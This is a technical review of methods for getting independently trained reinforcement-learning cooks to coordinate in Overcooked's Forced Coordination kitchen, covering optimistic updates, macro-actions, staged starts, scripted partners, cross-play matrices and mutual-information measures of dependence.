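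In six Overcooked tasks, optimistic MAPPO matched or beat the other methods. In the Random3 task, agents trained with a rival method settled for having one agent do the deliveries, while the optimistic agents learned to circle the corridor and deliver faster. But the optimistic agents shared a network and had a centralised critic, so the result is only weak evidence about cooks that learn independently. Hysteretic learning with a deep Q-network did poorly in the same tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that its value estimates kept rising as they made it more optimistic, and that too much optimism lowered its scores.

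Optimism seems most promising just after a pair's first soup, because the pair will probably fail many times before the next one, and ordinary updates could make the useful actions rarer again. Optimism may do harm before any reward arrives. If the code rescales advantages to have an average of zero, the critic's random errors give some actions positive advantages. The optimistic update reinforces those actions and never corrects them, which could lock in arbitrary habits early. It's therefore safer to turn optimism on after the first soup, or to start with an $\eta$ of about 0.5. The change takes about one line of code, and the cooks don't have to share anything.

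### Macro-actions

Another option is to shorten the sequence with macro-actions. A macro-action is a ready-made routine that runs for several time steps, such as walking to an onion and picking it up. The learner chooses between routines instead of single moves.

Xiao, Tan and Amato (2022), in *Asynchronous Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to a different Overcooked game, in which three agents prepare a salad of lettuce, tomato and onion. The agents' macro-actions included "Get-Tomato", "Chop" and "Deliver". On one of the two maps, which has a wall down the middle, the agents also had "Go-Counter", in which an agent goes to the central counter cell and puts down or picks up an object.

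Routines take different amounts of time, so each agent updates only when its own routine ends. If the routine lasted $\tau$ steps and earned a discounted total of $r^c$, its advantage is

$$\hat A = r^c + \gamma^{\tau} V(h') - V(h),$$

where $V(h)$ and $V(h')$ are the critic's predictions before and after. In the fully independent version, each agent has its own actor and critic and uses only its own experience.

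Over 20 trials, independent agents with macro-actions solved the task well on both maps, while agents that chose single moves began to learn but performed poorly. On the divided map, the agent on the right learned to pass items over while the two on the left made the salad. Adding a separate centralised critic for each agent sped up learning and raised final returns on that map.

Macro-actions didn't solve every coordination problem. In a box-pushing game, two robots could earn the most by pushing a big box together, but a robot that pushed it alone received a penalty. Even with macro-actions, the independent robots learned to push two small boxes instead. Xiao and colleagues explain that neither robot's critic could detect when the other robot had caused the penalty.

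In Forced Coordination, four routines would be enough for a soup. The supply cook needs "pass an onion" and "pass a dish", and the pot cook needs "load an onion" and "fill a dish and deliver". Making one soup then takes eight choices, four by each cook. If each cook also has the option to wait and picks at random, the chance of getting all eight right the first time is

$$(1/3)^8 \approx 1 \text{ in } 6{,}600.$$

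Cooks choosing at random among six single actions have about a 1 in 17 trillion chance of getting just the 17 interactions right the first time. Both figures understate the chance of success, since a pair can recover from a wrong choice, but they show how much the routines help.

An experimenter who provides routines has already solved part of the problem. A supply cook with a "pass an onion" routine doesn't have to discover that the counter is useful, only when to use the routine. This is fine if the goal is a working pair, but it doesn't show whether independent learners can find the handoff themselves. A good compromise is to provide "get an onion" and "go to the counter" as separate routines and keep the single moves available, as Xiao and colleagues did.

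### Starting partway through the recipe

An experimenter can also begin some episodes with part of the work already done, so that the pair reaches a reward sooner. The natural order is backwards from delivery:

| Starting state | Interactions left | New skill |
|---|---|---|
| Cooked soup in a pot, dish on the shared counter | 3 | Pot cook fills the dish and delivers |
| Cooked soup in a pot, counter empty | 5 | Supply cook passes a dish |
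| Two onions in a pot, a third on the counter | 7 | Pot cook loads an onion |
| Two onions in a pot, counter empty | 9 | Supply cook passes an onion |
| Normal start | 17 | Cooks repeat the onion handoff |

Suppose an untrained pair has a 30% chance of getting each interaction right during an episode. The pair would deliver in 2.7% of episodes from the first starting state, but in about one in 770 million from the normal start. Each stage also adds a skill that is rewarded immediately, because the partner has already learned the later steps.

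Staged starts are a proposal with no direct evidence in Forced Coordination. The nearest published method, in *OvercookedV2*, mixes extra states into training to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners, not to help them find their first soup. It would make sense to keep some normal starts throughout training, and to move to the next stage once the pair delivers in at least half of the episodes at the current one. Staged starts don't require the cooks to share anything, but the experimenter must be able to reset the game to any state.

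#### Learning with a competent partner

The other kind of head start is to train one cook with a partner that can already do its job, such as a simple script. In the delay model, if the pot cook always uses what it receives, the supply cook's escape time falls from $1/(40p_0^2)$ to about $1/(20p_0)$. When the starting probability $p_0$ is 0.01, it falls from 250 to about 5.

The usual risk is that the learner lets its partner do everything, as Carroll and colleagues found in most kitchens. To prevent this, they started with self-play and then phased in the human model. They skipped this step in Forced Coordination, where the learner can't leave the work to its partner.

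The partner has to be competent enough to pass things or use them, but it doesn't have to be an expert. Carroll and colleagues' human models scored much lower in this kitchen than in most of the others. Mahlau and colleagues trained an agent with simulated partners that ranged from random to nearly optimal, then tested it with a model of human play. It beat every earlier method in four of the standard kitchens but not in Forced Coordination. They say good behaviour is hard to learn there because the reward depends so much on the other agent. The agent probably learned little from practising with the weakest partners.

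An experimenter could produce two learned cooks by training the pot cook with a scripted supply cook, then training a new supply cook with that pot cook held fixed, and finally letting both learn together. The cooks never share weights or experience, but their convention comes from the script. A successful pair therefore shows that separate learners can acquire and keep the sequence, but not that they can invent it.

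### What to try, by symptom

Counting four events per episode is enough to narrow down which of these remedies a failed pair needs: objects the supply cook puts on the shared counter, objects the pot cook picks up from it, onions put in pots, and soups delivered. An untrained pair's counts are a useful baseline, since cooks acting at random occasionally complete a handoff.

| Symptom | Check first | Then try, in this order |
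|---|---|---|
| No handoffs, or no more than an untrained pair | Do both cooks receive the shaped reward? Has the policy stopped exploring? | Longer training with more entropy; staged starts; a scripted partner; a novelty reward; macro-actions |
| Handoffs but no soup | Which object is missing, and does the counter fill up? | Fixing the reward for dishes; starting from the state where the pair gets stuck; a scripted partner for the cook that is failing |
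| One soup, then collapse | Did the shaped reward run out? Does the pair still make soup when it samples its actions? | Keeping the shaped reward for longer; larger batches; optimistic updates; staged starts that end in frequent soups |

When there are no handoffs, the counts show which cook to help. If the supply cook puts nothing on the counter, it needs a partner that uses the objects it passes, so that passing leads to reward. If objects pile up there, the pot cook needs practice with a stocked counter. Giving both cooks the shaped reward is a sensible first step because it takes less work than a more thorough redesign of the reward, like the one in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*. *MEAL* found that shared shaped rewards worked best overall in its easiest kitchens, although rewarding each agent only for its own actions led to better solutions in some of them.

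If the cooks hand items across the counter but make no soup, they have already learned the hardest part, so rewarding exploration in general is likely to waste training time. A novelty reward could even make things worse by encouraging the cooks to clutter the counter. Watching one recorded game is usually a quicker way to find where they get stuck than training further. For instance, if the pot cook is standing beside an empty pot with a dish in its hands, starting some episodes in that position gives it many chances to learn to put the dish down.

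Optimistic updates are best suited to a pair that has made one soup and then stopped. Saving the networks every time a pair delivers lets the experimenter restart from just before the collapse and compare several remedies from the same point. If the pair recovers when the shaped reward is turned back on, the annealing schedule probably caused the collapse.

Peer-learning corrections aren't in the table because their best results come from games where each agent already gets a clear signal from the other's choices. They may be worth testing on pairs that make some soup but are stuck in a selfish habit.

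Any remedy's success rate should come from new seeds, with normal starts and no scripted partner in the final test. Rerunning only the failed seeds is misleading, because some would have succeeded the second time anyway. If a learner succeeds on 16% of runs, rerunning 20 failures with fresh randomness should produce about three successes even without the remedy.

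## Testing whether a successful pair has learned a convention

A high score shows that two policies work well together, but not which of each other's habits the cooks rely on or whether pairs trained from other seeds have the same habits. The easiest first step in finding out is to log how a pair passes objects. The experimenter can then disturb a game to see whether the pair recovers, and finally swap cooks between pairs trained from different seeds.

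### Logging the handoffs

For each soup, we can record the order in which the three onions and the dish cross the counter, and which cell each one uses. A pair may pass onions for the next soup while the current one cooks, so it helps to assign each object to the soup it ends up in. There are 324 possible patterns, and a simple summary is the share of soups that follow the pair's most common one. The cooks should sample their actions in these games, because a greedy pair repeats the same game.

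A regular pattern doesn't prove that the cooks respond to each other. *OvercookedV2* points out that when a game has no randomness and always starts the same way, agents can get the best possible score by each following a fixed list of actions. A supply cook could pass an onion every ten steps whatever its partner did, and the pot cook could collect them on a matching schedule. They would score well, but neither would depend on the other in the way a sequential convention requires.

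### Disturbing a game

To test for dependence, change one thing partway through a game and let the pair continue:

| Change | What an adaptable pair does |
|---|---|
| Move an onion from the top shared cell to the middle one | The pot cook walks down and takes it |
| Remove an onion from the shared counter | The supply cook passes another |
| Freeze the supply cook for 20 steps | The pot cook waits or does other work, then carries on |
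| Freeze the pot cook for 20 steps | The supply cook stops before it blocks the counter |
| Add a spare dish to the shared counter | The pair uses it or works around it |

Recovery is measured by the number of soups the pair delivers in the rest of the game, compared with an undisturbed game from the same state. If a pair normally delivers six more soups but delivers five after a 20-step freeze, it has lost little more than the frozen time, whereas a pair that delivers none hasn't recovered.

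Trained agents can fail this kind of test. *OvercookedV2* describes people playing with the agents in Carroll and colleagues' online demo. In Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, the agents stopped making progress if a person left dishes on several counters. Some stood in a corner, while others kept putting down an onion and picking it up again. They could still perform every step of the recipe, but they had rarely seen a kitchen in that state.

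### Swapping partners between seeds

Cross-play means pairing agents that were trained in different runs. The self-play score, by contrast, comes from cooks that trained together. Two seeds allow two new pairings in Forced Coordination, because either seed can provide the supply cook. Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, average the two. If $s_i$ and $p_i$ are the supply cook and pot cook from seed $i$, the cross-play score is

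$$J_{XP}(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(s_i,p_j) + J(s_j,p_i)\big].$$

It is more informative to keep the two scores separate in a cross-play matrix. Here is an invented example with four successful seeds:

| | Pot cook 1 | Pot cook 2 | Pot cook 3 | Pot cook 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Supply cook 1** | 200 | 180 | 20 | 0 |
| **Supply cook 2** | 180 | 200 | 0 | 20 |
| **Supply cook 3** | 0 | 20 | 180 | 0 |
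| **Supply cook 4** | 20 | 0 | 0 | 180 |

The self-play scores on the diagonal average 190 and the other twelve scores average 37, a gap of 153. Cooks from seeds 3 and 4 succeed only with the partners they trained with, as we would expect if the pairs had learned separate conventions. Seeds 1 and 2 can exchange cooks with little loss in score, so their habits are compatible. The averages don't show these differences between seeds, which is a good reason to publish the whole matrix.

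Only successful seeds belong in the matrix, since a pair that never learned to make soup would mostly add zeros. Cross-play between independent learners therefore requires many training runs. The two IPPO pairs that apparently delivered soup in the 25-seed experiment allow only two new pairings. At the same success rate, 110 seeds would produce about nine successful pairs and 72 new pairings. Because each cook would appear in eight of these pairings, they would provide much less evidence than 72 separate experiments.

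Weak scores off the diagonal don't prove that the conventions are incompatible. *OvercookedV2* demonstrates this with a toy game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has its own two light bulbs, and pressing it lights the even-numbered one if the animal is a cat and the odd-numbered one if it is a dog. Bob sees which bulb is lit and guesses the animal.

Bob never needs to know which button Alice prefers, because "even" always means "cat". But when the researchers trained ten pairs separately, each Bob learned only about the bulbs that his own Alice lit and failed with other Alices, so the matrix had a strong diagonal even though the pairs had nothing to agree on. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with all ten Alices.

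### Unfamiliar states or incompatible conventions?

*OvercookedV2* tests which of these explanations fits the original kitchens. The researchers trained ten agents in ordinary self-play, and ten more that started their practice games from a wider range of states. To collect those states, they had every possible pair in the second group play together and saved every tenth state. Each agent then trained with itself, starting from randomly chosen saved states. The researchers repeated this collection and training ten times without increasing the total number of training steps.

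| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, wider states | Cross-play, wider states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 ± 1 | 257 ± 2 | 259 | 255 ± 6 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 ± 1 | 138 ± 70 | 200 ± 2 | 193 ± 21 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 ± 8 | 96 ± 72 | 269 ± 44 | 198 ± 50 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 ± 14 | 59 ± 57 | 184 ± 15 | 140 ± 38 |

The ± figures are standard deviations. With ordinary training in Forced Coordination, some new pairings did as well as the original pairs, while others delivered almost nothing. Training with the wider states reduced the gap from 61 points to 8, and no pairing failed completely.

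None of these agents trained with a partner from another run, so they could not have agreed on a convention with one. *OvercookedV2* therefore concludes that poor cross-play in the original kitchens comes largely from unfamiliar states. That seems right for Forced Coordination, and it fits Lauffer and colleagues' finding that a cook who can watch its partner usually needs little prior agreement.

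The test was favourable, though, because the saved states came from the same ten agents that later played together. Each agent had therefore practised in the situations its future partners would create. All ten also trained on the same collection of states, which may have given them similar habits. A harder test would be to train two groups of agents on separate collections of states and then pair agents across the groups. The two cooks in each pair also shared a network, so the result may not hold for cooks with separate networks.

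A scripted partner can show which habit causes a failure. For example, an experimenter could pair a pot cook with one script that always passes the dish first and another that always uses the bottom cell. If the pot cook fails only with the first script, the experimenter can train it further with its original partner, starting from states where a dish is waiting and the pots are empty. If it then succeeds with the first script, it had failed because those states were unfamiliar.

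### Where distinct conventions appear

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, searched for different conventions deliberately. Their method, CoMeDi, trains one pair normally, then trains each new pair to score well together but badly with the earlier pairs. The loss for pair $n$ is

$$-J(\pi_n,\pi_n) + \alpha J(\pi_n,\pi^*) - \beta J_M(\pi_n,\pi^*),$$

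where $\pi^*$ is the earlier pair that works best with the new one, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The first term rewards self-play and the second penalises cross-play.

The third term discourages a form of cheating that the researchers call a handshake. A cook might put a dish in an odd place at the start of the game and stop cooperating if its partner doesn't pick it up. Cross-play scores would then be low even if both pairs made soup the same way. To prevent this, CoMeDi uses practice games that begin with a random mix of actions from the new pair and the earlier one. At a random moment, the new pair takes over and must score well from there, so a cook that sabotages the game after a failed handshake loses reward.

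In a small game where two players move along a line, a player deliberately stepped off the end in 16% of cross-play games when $\beta$ was zero. This never happened with the positive values Sarkar and colleagues tried.

They also trained an agent on eight conventions for Coordination Ring and had 25 people play with it. It scored 3.68 on average, compared with 2.08 for an ordinary self-play agent and 3.25 for an expert human partner. Twenty of the 25 mostly followed the convention that ordinary self-play had found, and the rest mostly followed one of two other conventions. Nobody stuck to a single convention throughout.

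Cooks have more to agree on in Coordination Ring than in Forced Coordination. They share a ring, and if one goes clockwise and the other anticlockwise, they block each other, which can't happen when a counter separates them. In *OvercookedV2*, a 71-point gap remained in Coordination Ring even with the wider training states, partly because self-play scores had also improved.

Running CoMeDi in Forced Coordination would be a good way to check whether rival conventions exist there. The test would need to guard especially carefully against handshakes, because a supply cook can reduce any partner's score to zero by passing nothing.

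*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also attributes failures with new partners partly to free-riding, where one agent learns to leave the work to the other and then meets a partner who won't do it. This explanation is more plausible in kitchens where one cook can make soup alone than in Forced Coordination.

### Training with more varied partners

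*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* creates varied partners by penalizing each one for getting close to a chosen state, so it has to find another way to make soup. The main agent trains half the time with a copy of itself and half the time with these partners. As training continues, the method less often blocks states needed to make soup, such as picking up a dish.

These are some of the results in Forced Coordination, with standard deviations across ten seeds:

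| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 200 ± 29 | 10 ± 11 |
| FCP, which trains with other agents and their earlier versions | 128 ± 37 | 140 ± 9 |
| MEP | 38 ± 21 | 43 ± 10 |
| State blocking | 193 ± 10 | 160 ± 23 |

State blocking had the highest cross-play score by a clear margin. MEP had the smallest gap between self-play and cross-play scores of the four methods, but only because its agents played badly with everyone, so the gap should never be reported without both scores.

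IPPO agents scored about 200 in self-play in this study and in *OvercookedV2*, but their cross-play scores were 10 in this study and 138 in *OvercookedV2*. The agents that scored 10 trained for 30 million steps instead of 10 million, had networks with memory, and had an entropy weight of 0.01 instead of 0.04. Longer training with less exploration could plausibly leave agents familiar with fewer states, but neither study varied these settings one at a time. A low cross-play score therefore can't be attributed to the kitchen alone.

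Shaped rewards can also give agents different habits. Powell and colleagues tested this in three other Overcooked kitchens, two of which have separate areas that encourage or force cooperation. The test partners were MAPPO agents, each trained with randomly chosen weights on six shaped rewards.

Their baseline was TrajeDi, which trains a varied population together with one agent that learns to play well with all of it. They also trained ten such agents, using either the same shaped reward for all of them or a different one for each, and combined them by majority vote. The table gives the average reward for deliveries, and the last column uses weights spread evenly over the possible range.

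| Kitchen | One agent | Ten agents, same shaping | Ten agents, different shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random3 | 20.6 | 67.4 | 131.4 |
| Random0_Medium | 15.0 | 36.2 | 58.7 |
| Unident_S | 22.5 | 35.8 | 69.7 |

Voting raised the scores, and varying the shaped reward raised them by a further 62% to 95%. Choosing the weights with a small prediction network produced an even larger gain of 119% in Unident_S.

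In Forced Coordination, the rule for rewarding dishes could have a similar effect. A supply cook that earns points for a dish only while soup is cooking has a reason to pass it last, while one that earns points for any dish may pass it early. Agents trained with the same rule but different seeds may therefore look more compatible with each other than Forced Coordination agents are in general, so a cross-play test should include some trained with a different rule.

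### Measuring dependence from recorded games

Tessera and colleagues looked for dependence without changing the game or swapping partners. They used conditional mutual information, written $I(X;Y\mid Z)$, which measures how much $X$ helps to predict $Y$ for someone who already knows $Z$. For cooks $i$ and $j$ at step $t$, $O$ is what a cook currently observes, $A$ is its action, and $\tau_{t-1}$ is its record of earlier observations and actions. They estimated four quantities:

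- **History use**, $I(\tau^i_{t-1};A^i_t\mid O^i_t)$, is how much a cook's past helps to predict its action, beyond what it sees now.
- **Partner information**, $I(\tau^i_{t-1},O^i_t;A^j_t\mid\tau^j_{t-1},O^j_t)$, is how much one cook's past and current view add to a prediction of the other's action.
- **Simultaneous coupling**, $I(A^i_t;A^j_t\mid O^i_t,O^j_t)$, is how closely the cooks' actions are linked at the same step, given what both see.
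- **Influence over time** is the average of $I(\tau^i_{t-1};A^j_t\mid\tau^j_{t-1})$ over the game. It measures how much one cook's past helps to predict the other's next action.

They divided each measure by the remaining uncertainty about the action, which gives a value between 0 and 1. To allow for estimation error, they shuffled each cook's actions within each game and counted a measure as present only if it exceeded its average in the shuffled games.

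| Measure | Forced Coordination, no memory | Forced Coordination, with memory | Original kitchens where present |
|---|---|---|---|
| History use | 0.15 | 0.12 | 5 of 5 |
| Partner information | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1 of 5 |
| Simultaneous coupling | 0.02 | 0.01 | 5 of 5 |
| Influence over time | 0.06 | 0.01 | 2 of 5 |

Memory didn't significantly improve scores in any of the five kitchens. Tessera and colleagues interpret the coupling as a sign of "rigid positional conventions" in many of them.

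These estimates are too inaccurate to support that conclusion. A network without memory chooses its action only from its current observation, so its true history use must be zero, but the estimate is 0.15. The true simultaneous coupling must also be zero, because both cooks see the whole kitchen and choose separately. Shuffling probably doesn't correct the error, because it breaks the link between the actions and the state of the kitchen as well as the links between the cooks.

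Influence over time is the most useful of the four measures here because it leaves out the current observation, so it can detect a pot cook's reaction to what the supply cook has just done. But it misses most of a handoff. Once an onion has been on the counter for a step, it is part of the pot cook's own past, so picking it up no longer counts as the supply cook's influence. The value could therefore be close to zero even for a pair who depend on each other for every soup. Freezing the supply cook and watching what the pot cook does is a more direct test.
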